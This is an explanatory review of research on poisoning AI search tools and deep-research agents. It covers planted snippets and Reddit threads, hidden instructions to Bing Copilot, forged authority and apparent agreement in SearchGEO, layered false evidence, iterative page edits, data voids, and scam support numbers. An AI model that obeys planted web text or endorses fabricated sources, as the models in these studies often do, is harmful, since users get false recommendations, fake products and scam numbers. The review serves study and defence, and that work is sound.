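| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the public addresses that each open system retrieved. Gemini did not cite Facebook, either here or in Grossman and colleagues' study, probably because the site blocks Google-Extended.

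The researchers say that deep-research agents commonly rely on a small set of public pages, but OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages in 176 reports. The agent may have read others without citing them, or OpenAI may have designed it to avoid them. Other AI products use public pages more. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by the marketing company Profound in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity.

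To measure how often a page comes back, the researchers define its recurrence:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

*Q* is a group of related questions, |Q| is the number of questions in it, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent *A* retrieves for question *q*. The term in square brackets is 1 if page *u* is in that set and 0 if it isn't. Recurrence is the share of the group's questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner, so that video's recurrence is 1.

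Few pages came close to that. The researchers call a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in a group, which is a low threshold. STORM had 163 recurring public pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Each system had the most recurring pages on canceling Xfinity, which people often discuss on forums. No system had more than one on weight-loss supplements, possibly because health authorities' websites dominate the results.

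A recurring page can reach more than one agent. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, but both got their results from the same Google search service, so agents that use different indexes might share fewer.

### The effect of one added sentence

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a short addition to a recurring page could get an agent to recommend something that doesn't exist. They did this entirely in simulation and posted nothing on the live web. Their software sat between the agent and the search service and added a sentence of about 13 words to the chosen page's snippet, but only when the agent's own search returned that page.

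For each system and topic, they chose the public page that the system had retrieved most often in earlier runs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the additions after seeing 80% of the questions in the group. It also wrote the agents' reports. The researchers recorded three events:

- *Exposure* (E): the search returns the chosen page and the agent receives the added text.
- *Citation* (C): the report cites the altered page.
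- *Mention* (M): the report names the invented product or business.

A report can cite the page without naming the product. No report named it without exposure, so the overall chance of a mention is:

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

Pr[M | E] is the chance of a mention in runs where exposure occurred. For STORM, this gives 76.2% × 48.6% ≈ 37%.

| Result of altering one page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
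| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation, exposed runs only | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

In exposed runs, 38% to 51% of reports named the invented product, according to the study's introduction and detailed results, but the abstract describes this range as the share of reports that cite the added text. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product, and 34% to 61% cited the altered page.

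In one example, the researchers invented an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca and added a sentence about it to the snippet for a Reddit post. Co-STORM's report described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and linked to Reddit. In another test, OmniThink's report praised Sol Azteca's tacos but cited the websites of two real Austin restaurants. The report listed the altered Reddit thread as a source but didn't cite it for that claim.

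The results also varied by subject. In exposed runs, a fake alternative to the AAA roadside service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, compared with 0% to 30% for a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that a model may be more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. Each percentage comes from a small number of runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate to between 33% and 46%, mainly because the agent was more likely to retrieve at least one of them.

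A snippet is short, so 13 extra words make up a large part of it. The researchers therefore also gave the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three of them. The added text was at most 4% of everything retrieved, but 30% to 53% of reports in exposed runs mentioned the invented product. Across all runs, the rate was 18% to 31%. The abstract wrongly presents the 30% to 53% range as citation rates from altering an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic-based communities.

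### What the simulation leaves out

A real comment would have to get past the site's moderators, and a search engine would have to index it. In the snippet test, the search engine would also have to choose that comment for the snippet. The simulation skipped all of these steps. If, for illustration, a comment had a 50% chance of staying up and a 50% chance of appearing in the snippet, STORM's 37% would fall to about 9%. Nobody has measured the real chances.

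Moderation varies widely. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that Reddit communities with well-established rules and institutions did more to police misinformation, while others consistently upvoted unreliable content. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

The researchers couldn't test the attack on OpenAI's or Gemini's agent without publishing false information, which they considered unethical. The open systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might reject more of the invented products. However, the researchers put the additions at the end of each thread, where software is most likely to cut them off. None of the several defenses they tested stopped the attack without making the reports worse.

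After an early version of the study came out, moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements said that people were already trying this kind of manipulation. The moderators changed their practices in response. The researchers then ran another simulation with 460 questions adapted from communities like that one. Most of the questions were about substances that US regulators have not approved.

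Co-STORM recommended or mentioned an invented compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%). It received the added text for only 99 questions, but mentioned the compound in 46.5% of those cases, close to its rate in the main test. The overall rate was lower mainly because these questions were more varied, so fewer led to an altered page.

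## What makes a model endorse a claim it has retrieved?

A model endorses a claim when it presents the claim as its own advice or finding. Suppose a weedkiller company says on its website that its product is the best on the market. An AI search tool that retrieves the page would endorse the claim by telling the user to buy the product. It could also ignore the page, cite it for the price, or report that the company calls its product the best, all without endorsing the claim.

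An answer can also endorse a claim without citing the page it came from. OmniThink's report praised Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, and linked to other restaurants. Links are therefore a poor measure of how much a page influenced the advice. Early researchers mostly measured how much space an answer gave to a page, and later researchers began to check what the answer recommended.

### Early work on visibility

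Generative engine optimization (GEO) became a research field in November 2023, when Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term. They wanted to help website owners, whom they expected to lose visitors to AI answers. Their main measure, visibility, is roughly a page's share of the words in an answer, with more weight on sentences near the top:

visibility(c) = Σ |s| e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

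The upper sum covers the sentences that cite page *c*, and the lower sum covers the whole answer. Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position and *n* is the number of sentences. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

In the main test in "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization", GPT-3.5 answered each question from Google's top five results, one of which a language model had rewritten. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the often-repeated figure of "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised visibility to 25.2%, while repeating keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it to 17.7%.

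When the researchers rewrote all five pages to cite more sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They saw this as good news for small websites. But visibility doesn't show whether the model endorsed a page's claims, since a sentence criticizing the page would count as much as an equally long one praising it.

Most later GEO researchers have also kept the set of retrieved pages fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). This isolates the effect of the rewriting but does not test whether a search would have returned the page.

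### Steering Bing and Perplexity

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) directly measured recommendations from real AI products. The researchers published pages about invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend one. Some of the pages contained instructions to the AI in text too small and pale for visitors to notice.

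In one test, Copilot always recommended both of two similar invented cameras until hidden instructions were added to one camera's page. It then recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other, because it often left the other out. In another test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The hidden instructions raised the share of tests in which Copilot recommended the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the figure for the real cameras (57.9%).

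The attack also worked on Perplexity. With four competing products, each seller gained by attacking, regardless of what the others did, but all did worse when everyone attacked than when nobody did. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. When faced with several attacks, Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

The researchers told the tools to search the website where they had published their pages, so that the tools would retrieve them. But one attack worked with an ordinary question about the researchers' own laboratory, for which they already controlled a page that ranked well.

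### Planted results in SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, by Chen and colleagues, introduces SearchGEO, a framework released in June 2026 that measures endorsement across many models. Its 44 questions are split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question has a target, usually an invented brand, that planted pages were meant to make the model recommend.

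Software between the model and the search engine took ten real Google results, replaced the top one or top three with planted pages, and returned the list to the model. The researchers tried six versions of the attack on 13 models. When they ran every question without planted pages, no model recommended a target in any of the 572 runs.

| Attack | What the planted material imitates | Average success rate |
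| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | An ordinary page, with commands to the AI that visitors can't see | 0.3% |
| Hidden claims | The same page, with hidden text that reads like evidence | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A neutral page whose search snippet recommends the brand | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | An institution's study, an expert's forum post or a professional's article | 14.2% |
| Apparent agreement | A review, a news story and a forum post by three unconnected authors | 24.8% |
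| Authority plus citations | An authoritative source, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

The instructions that had steered Copilot in 2024 almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for hidden claims in the same parts of the same pages. The researchers argue that safety training has taught models to recognize and refuse commands in web pages, but a false claim contains no command and looks like the evidence the model was supposed to find.

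Success also varied by subject. Combining authority with citations worked in 65.7% of cases on consumer technology and 42.0% on law, but only 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance. Similarly, the deep-research agents in Zhang and colleagues' study were less likely to mention a fake cryptocurrency than a fake roadside service. Models may be more careful where bad advice is more dangerous, though neither study tested this explanation.

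Some attacks changed the advice without producing a recommendation. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it moved toward the attacker's goal. Among failed attempts that combined authority and citations, 15.0% still raised the score by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer without planted pages.

### Differences between the models

The overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

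| Model | All attacks | Apparent agreement | Authority plus citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The models that did well seem to have succeeded in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and the researchers suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times, so it had more chances to find clean pages.

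GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have biased the results in its favor. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, and GPT-5.4 mini remained about as hard to fool. Claude Opus 4.7 also agreed with GPT-5.4 mini's judgments on a sample of answers.

GPT-5.4 mini's low rate didn't carry over to a different kind of question. In a smaller test, the models recommended add-on "skills" for AI agents, and three planted pages promoted a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini endorsed the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed it, but also rejected some genuine software. In all ten related cases, GPT-5.4 mini gave the user the exact command to install the fake skill.

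### Why more sources helped and more copies didn't

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to test whether the number of planted pages or the number of separate sources makes a model more likely to endorse a claim. The success rate rose from 39% to 55% to 77% as the number of apparently independent sources increased from one to three, but stayed roughly flat when the same institutional page was copied instead.

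Agreement among independent sources is normally good evidence. If a claim starts with certain odds of being true, and each source is *L* times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, then after *n* independent sources:

odds after = odds before × Lⁿ

For example, suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true and *L* is 3. One source raises this to 25%, and three independent sources raise it to 75%. If one person wrote all three pages, they count as one source, and the probability should still be 25%. A model may not do this calculation, but Gemini's answers changed as though the three pages were independent sources.

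Identical copies are easy to discount because they show that the text has one origin. Three differently written pages don't reveal a shared origin, and the attack works as long as they look unconnected. Combining authority with citations links the pages to each other, which should make a careful reader more suspicious, since a review that repeats a study adds little to it. Yet this combination worked at least as well as apparent agreement on all ten non-Gemini models.

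The planted pages' position among the ten results made no clear difference. Three agreeing planted pages succeeded 77.3% of the time at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. With only about 44 cases for each position, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test also covered only the order of pages the model had already received, not whether a search would return them.

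### What the success rates assume

SearchGEO's attack success rate is the chance that the model endorses a claim after the search has returned the planted pages. It leaves out the chance that the tool searches and the chance that the search returns those pages.

An attacker who wants sources to appear to agree has to get several pages returned together. Suppose each of three pages has an independent 30% chance of appearing in the results. All three would appear in 2.7% of searches, and if the attack then succeeded 24.8% of the time, it would work in about 0.7% of searches. The true figure would be somewhat higher because one or two of the pages might sometimes be enough, and higher still on a narrow subject with few competing pages.

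The setup also helped the attacker because three planted pages replaced Google's top three results, which were probably some of the model's best sources. In a live search, those results might still appear and contradict the false pages.

These assumptions matter less for comparing models, because every model faced the same planted pages. The setup is unlikely to explain the large gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. But the 31.4% doesn't mean that someone who publishes a false page will get Gemini to repeat it about a third of the time.

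### False evidence in layers

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) dropped part of this assumption by letting the models choose which pages to open. The study used a private collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 false ones promoting invented brands. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, and the model had to request a page to read its text.

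The false pages came in three versions. At the first level, a page such as a personal post only states that the product is good. At the second, a buying guide or review includes the same claim in ordinary advice. At the third, the page supports the claim with ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback. The number of false pages stays the same, so a rise in endorsement between levels can't come from adding more pages.

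Researchers gave ten models 120 product questions and counted how often a model that had seen an invented brand then recommended it.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim within ordinary advice | Claim with false evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
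| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

The percentages suggest only about 60 relevant cases per level for each model, so small differences mean little. Eight of the ten models did worse with false evidence than with bare claims. The models also became worse at recognizing that the evidence was unreliable. Their average score for this, judged by GPT-5.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.02 to 0.33. The researchers call this the "corroboration trap".

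Both SearchGEO and the study by Bi and colleagues suggest that apparent support makes a false claim more convincing, but their endorsement rates differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target in SearchGEO, while the newer and larger Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed about half of the best-supported false brands in the other study. Some of the difference arises because Bi and colleagues counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering" and asked only about products, while half of SearchGEO's questions concerned health or finance.

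Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B endorsed fewer false brands when they could search and read for themselves than when they received the text of the top results at once and had to answer immediately. However, they weren't much better at recognizing why the evidence was bad. Turning on explicit reasoning also lowered the endorsement rate, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen.

Models rarely checked the claims. After seeing a false brand, they searched for independent evidence about it and opened a new, genuine page only about 2% of the time. A prompt that warned them about false evidence raised this to about 17%. According to the paper's abstract, checking rarely led to a correction, but the detailed results don't quite support this. Warned models that had accepted a false brand and then found independent evidence dropped the brand in 17 of 23 cases. The larger problem was that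 models rarely looked for such evidence after accepting a brand.

Even true pages can lead a model to give wrong answers. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research on these attacks, cites an experiment in which accurate but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. A defense that looks only for falsehoods would not catch such evidence.

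### Editing a single page

A business that can't create several sources may still be able to edit one page that already appears in the results. In July 2026, Caville, Kayser and colleagues tested this in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, using questions about restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. They saved the pages that Claude retrieved, edited one copy, and gave Claude the set again in the same order. Any consistent change in its recommendations therefore came from the edit.

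To get a chosen real business to the top of Claude's list, a second copy of Claude revised the page up to 20 times, seeing after each attempt how the answer had changed. The experiment tested 23 editing techniques this way on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, 12 of them on the first attempt. It never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages. The researchers then tested each successful edit ten more times in fresh conversations, and the business kept first place in 80.5% of these tests. The edits were more reliable on Haiku (93.6%) than on Sonnet (58.3%).

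As in SearchGEO, claims worked better than instructions. Adding ranking claims or ready-made lists to the visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while adding instructions for the AI succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes noticed the instructions and warned about them, but it did so less consistently with false claims, which looked like normal website content.

In one trial, Sonnet went from reporting a claim to endorsing it. A tour company was missing from Sonnet's original list, and general praise on its page earned it only an honorable mention. After the attacker added invented review statistics like those Sonnet had cited for competitors, the company rose to second place, and Sonnet wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. The attacker then repeated the claim across many of the page's links, and the company dropped off the list. After one more revision, it ranked first, and Sonnet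 presented the invented figures as fact.

SIREN also shows the limits of Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score in SearchGEO. In the two sets of trials that used all 23 techniques on Claude Sonnet 5, the business reached first place 26.1% of the time. No trial succeeded on the first attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have found no weakness. It also takes less to get a model to recommend a real restaurant than an unfamiliar brand.

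The results come from only four questions and one company's models. The edits were allowed to contain lies, so the results don't show what an honest business could achieve. The study also didn't test whether a search would still return the page after the edits.

### The language of persuasion

Much of what works on these models is familiar from advertising. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines product listings and web pages that software had optimized to rise in a language model's ranking. It describes five devices that such text uses: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. One listing for a car-engine hose rose from tenth place to first with text that described a buyer trying several brands, criticized two competitors by name and concluded that this hose was the best.

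The target reached the top three in 57% of 1,152 attacks, compared with 17% of the time without the added text. The ranker was GPT-4o mini, so stronger models might respond differently.

Persuasive writing can also hide a product's faults. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, rewrote sellers' pages for products with known flaws and tested 22 variants of the attack on 600 recommendation cases. The rewriting made flawed products appear among the recommendations up to 83.2 percentage points more often.

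### Newer models and live pages

Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies. By November 2026, Kong, Wang and colleagues were testing ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6, Grok and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). They published pages for 80 invented brands on a public website, with six versions of each product that had the same specifications and almost the same price. One version kept its original description and reviews, and they rewrote each of the other five with a different GEO method.

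CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how a model ranks it, did best. ChatGPT ranked CORE's version first for 76.3% of brands, Grok for 67.5% and Gemini for 66.3%, compared with about 17% by chance. Some of the researchers had helped develop CORE, and they had also tuned its text using ChatGPT's rankings, which may have given it an advantage with ChatGPT.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly the opposite result, putting the original version first for 44.9% of brands and CORE's first for 2.6%. On average, it ranked CORE's version last. The difference probably isn't due to Claude receiving the text directly instead of opening the live pages, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also received the text directly and put CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands.

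The order of the pages mattered, unlike in SearchGEO. With all the prices equal, ChatGPT chose CORE's version for 93.8% of brands when its address came first and 73.8% when it came last. Gemini's results are harder to explain, because it chose CORE's version for 82.5% of brands when the order was random but for less than 30% when CORE's page was always first or always last.

These pages were on the live web, but in the main test the researchers gave the models all six addresses instead of having them search. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only a page listing the brand's products, CORE's share of first places fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

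One of the five methods was adding statistics, which had raised a page's visibility in the original GEO experiments. An automated check found that all 80 descriptions rewritten this way contained numbers the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". ChatGPT still ranked these versions above the originals on average, at 3.2 out of six compared with 5.3. Claude ranked them well below the originals, at 4.7 compared with 1.9.

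## What happens when someone publishes a false page for AI tools to find?

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. This took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim to people who asked about the subject.

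In SearchGEO and many similar experiments, software put the false pages directly into the search results. Germain did not insert his article this way. For it to affect an answer, crawlers had to find it, a search had to return it, and the models had to present its claim as fact.

Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. The test can't show why, because Claude may have searched a different index, answered without searching, or found the page and discounted it. Germain also reported that the other tools sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. When he added a line saying it wasn't satire, their answers seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

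The false claim appeared in the tools' answers within a day, too soon for any model to have learned it in training, so the tools must have been reading the page itself. Some commentators mistakenly described the stunt as an attack on training data, as in the title of *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog.

A reader's comment under the same post shows how quickly such an answer can change. On February 25, the reader asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about the hot-dog title. Grok still called Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion", but said that the article was a deliberate fake and described the BBC test. By then the hoax was in the news, so a search would have returned pages that exposed it.

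### Data voids

Gizmodo points out that Google's figures show almost no searches on the hot-dog topic. This made the topic easy to take over, because almost no other page competed with Germain's. It also means few people would have seen the false answer if he hadn't written about it.

Such a topic is a data void, where poor pages fill the search results because there are few or no reliable ones. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem in ordinary search engines before AI search tools were common, and researchers have since used the idea to explain why some chatbots have cited Kremlin propaganda.

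A simple model shows why a void helps. Suppose *n* other pages cover a subject, and a tool picks *k* pages at random to read. The chance that it reads a newly published page is:

P(page read) = k / (n + 1), or 1 if there are no more than k pages in total

If an AI tool chose ten pages on a topic to read at random, a new page would have a 1% chance of being read if there were 999 others, but would certainly be read if there were only nine. Real rankings are far from random, but a page with hardly any competitors doesn't need to rank well to be read.

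The extreme case is a false page about an invented subject. The person who invented the subject can write every page about it, so no page contradicts the claim, and the model has learned nothing about the subject in training.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested 56 data voids on the live web. They published one page for each void, waited 25 days, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Nearly all of those answers cited the page, but a few used its content without a link or listed the link without using the content.

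The team created all five kinds of void that Golebiewski and boyd had identified. The last column of the table compares each kind's odds of success with the average for all five, after adjusting for differences such as where the page was published. A figure of 2 would mean twice the average odds.

| Kind of void | Example from the test | Odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking news, before reliable reports appear | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | 3.57 |
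| A newly coined term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where offices switch off their sensors | 1.19 |
| An outdated term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over broken engagements and the like | 1.10 |
| An odd name for a familiar idea | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 0.74 |
| A loaded question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 0.29 |

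Only the first and last rows differ reliably from the average. The red-aircraft page appeared in eight of its nine answers, even though many reporters cover the Singapore Airshow. They had no reason to write about a rule that doesn't exist, which left a void inside a well-covered subject. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may do badly because they make the models more cautious.

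All the questions contained the invented term or claim. The researchers assumed that someone, perhaps in a forum for parents, had already persuaded the user to look it up. The 31% therefore applies only to a parent who asks about the invented supplement by name, not to one who asks which supplements are safe for children. When the researchers added more of a page's vocabulary to the neutral questions, ChatGPT's rate rose from 28.6% to 39.3%.

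### Getting the page into the index

The website where Guerra and colleagues published a page mattered far more than how they wrote it. They put some pages on a website more than six years old that Google already crawled. They put others on new sites and submitted only some of these to Google.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established site | 78.3% | 38.4% | 51.7% | 56% |
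| New site, submitted to Google | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The groups in the bottom two rows were on the same hosting service and both allowed AI companies' crawlers, but ChatGPT found pages only from the group that the researchers had submitted to Google. The groups covered different topics, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the result fits Rudzki's evidence that some of ChatGPT's results come from Google.

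The pages' style made no detectable difference. Most had features that GEO guides recommend, such as statistics and an early summary, and ten had none of them. The researchers could rule out that style doubled or halved the odds, but not that it had a smaller effect.

The user's tone didn't reliably change how often the page appeared, but it did affect whether the answer came with a warning. Of the 149 answers that cited the page or used its content, 40 expressed some doubt about it. ChatGPT expressed doubt in 7 of 13 cases when the question was skeptical, and Gemini in 1 of 18 when it was neutral. Across the experiment, about 22% of answers passed on the planted material with no warning.

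A warning on a false page may not stop AI tools from repeating its claims. In 2024, researchers posted fake studies of "bixonimania", a disease they had invented, and included the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*. Some peer-reviewed articles then cited the fake studies, so search tools could also find pages that seemed independent of the fake ones.

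When The Decoder searched for "Kyloren syndrome", a disease named after a *Star Wars* villain in a parody paper, Google's AI Overview presented it as real. ChatGPT's search identified the paper as satire. Perplexity didn't cite the paper and instead discussed the character's psychology.

### An invented company

In late 2025, the marketing-software company Ahrefs tried a harder version of the test, in which false pages contradicted a company's own website. Ahrefs invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and built a site for it. It then published three conflicting accounts of the company elsewhere, in a blog post, a Reddit discussion and a supposed investigation on Medium. The Xarumei site denied some of the details in these accounts.

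Ahrefs asked eight AI products 56 questions. Several, including Gemini and Perplexity, repeated invented details from the outside accounts. ChatGPT mostly relied on the company's denials, and Claude's answers expressed doubt that the company existed. Ahrefs concluded that a detailed false story can influence AI answers more than a company's official account, and advised companies to publish specific facts about themselves. Ahrefs sells software that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

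Roger Montti interpreted the test differently in Search Engine Journal. He argued that Xarumei had no history, customers or press coverage, so nothing marked its own site as more trustworthy than the other three sources, which were equally fictional. Many of the questions also took an invented detail for granted and asked for more about it. The outside accounts supplied such details and the official site mostly withheld them, so a tool looking for an answer would naturally use the outside accounts.

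The criticism is right about established companies. If someone published a false story about Nikon, a search would also return decades of reviews and news. But the test applies to new businesses, which are in much the same position as Xarumei. A start-up's first critic could easily have as much influence on an AI tool as the start-up itself.

### A concept, an opinion and a keyboard

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a paper from Fudan University in China, describes a more careful test covering ten tools, at least half of them Chinese-language. In a summary for Search Engine Journal, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports that four English-language tools cited an invented concept within a week, but that attempts with other topics mostly failed.

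In April 2026, the researchers published articles on three topics, each on nine public platforms. The first two topics were an invented method for handling fuel in space, called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", and an invented split keyboard. The third was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the articles added invented statistics. Over the next seven days, the researchers asked each tool about all three topics and checked the answers for links to their articles and for the invented names and numbers.

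| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space-engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Split keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns make the method look more successful than it was, because they count a tool's answers only from the day it first cited an article on that topic. Among all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

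The attempt on the debate about programmers probably failed because so many people had already written about it. The failure with the keyboard is more surprising, since the keyboard was as fictional as the space protocol. It probably happened because the researchers asked shopping questions, such as how the keyboard compared with others, which would bring up pages about real products. They acknowledge that the topics differed in several ways at once, so the test can't isolate the cause.

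They then tried ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, with three posts for each. Southern's summary fits the first three topics, but nine of these ten were picked up by at least one tool, and 32.4% of all answers cited a post. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread.

A citation didn't necessarily mean that an AI tool had repeated the false information. Once Perplexity had begun citing the articles on the space protocol, it linked to them in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. ByteDance's Doubao repeated invented details in 65.7% of its answers. DeepSeek cited nothing in either round. The researchers' count of repeated details would include an answer that mentioned a detail in order to question it, so a tool that repeated a detail didn't necessarily endorse it.

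### The value of a familiar address

To choose where to publish, the Fudan team had first collected 17,211 citations from the ten tools. On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of the ten sites that a tool cited most often. The team tried to open accounts on 22 such platforms and found that joining and posting were both fairly easy on 15. Some tools also favored their owners' sites. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4% of the citations in its Wenxin tool, about 14 times their share in the other tools.

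To test whether the choice of site mattered, the researchers wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known travel destinations. They published one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in AI answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited it. On a blog the researchers hosted themselves, 40 posts went uncited for a week.

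This seems to conflict with Germain's success on a personal website, but his site already existed and his subject had no competition. Guerra and colleagues also succeeded with an old site that Google crawled regularly, and got nothing from new sites that they left for crawlers to find. A new site may be invisible at first, whatever it contains.

Publishing 20 times as many posts on a favored site brought only about five times as many citations. The ten tools produced 24 citations with one post on an invented subject and 128 with 20 posts on another, although the two subjects may not have been equally easy to promote.

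The researchers deleted the false articles on their first three topics after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages on the space protocol when the test ended four days later. Old copies in an index probably explain this, as in Seiden and colleagues' test with sites that had gone offline.

Anyone can buy this kind of publicity. The Fudan team paid a GEO company $14 to promote an imaginary medical-imaging technique. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes of the payment, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details. This was one purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show whether $14 would be enough to promote a product that has competitors, such as a weedkiller.

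### Scam phone numbers

Unlike the hot-dog hoax, which used a question that hardly anyone asks, a scam needs a question that people ask every day, such as how to call an airline. With so many people asking, the scammer can make money even if the attack rarely works. A false page that changes 90% of the answers to a question that ten people ask would reach nine of them, while a fake phone number in 0.1% of the answers to a question that a million people ask would reach 1,000.

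People can't always check a support number on the company's own website, because some companies make their numbers hard to find and others have none. Particle.news' *Google’s AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action* describes a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, who lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google had shown. Swiggy offers support only by chat, so the many people who search for its phone number are searching in a data void.

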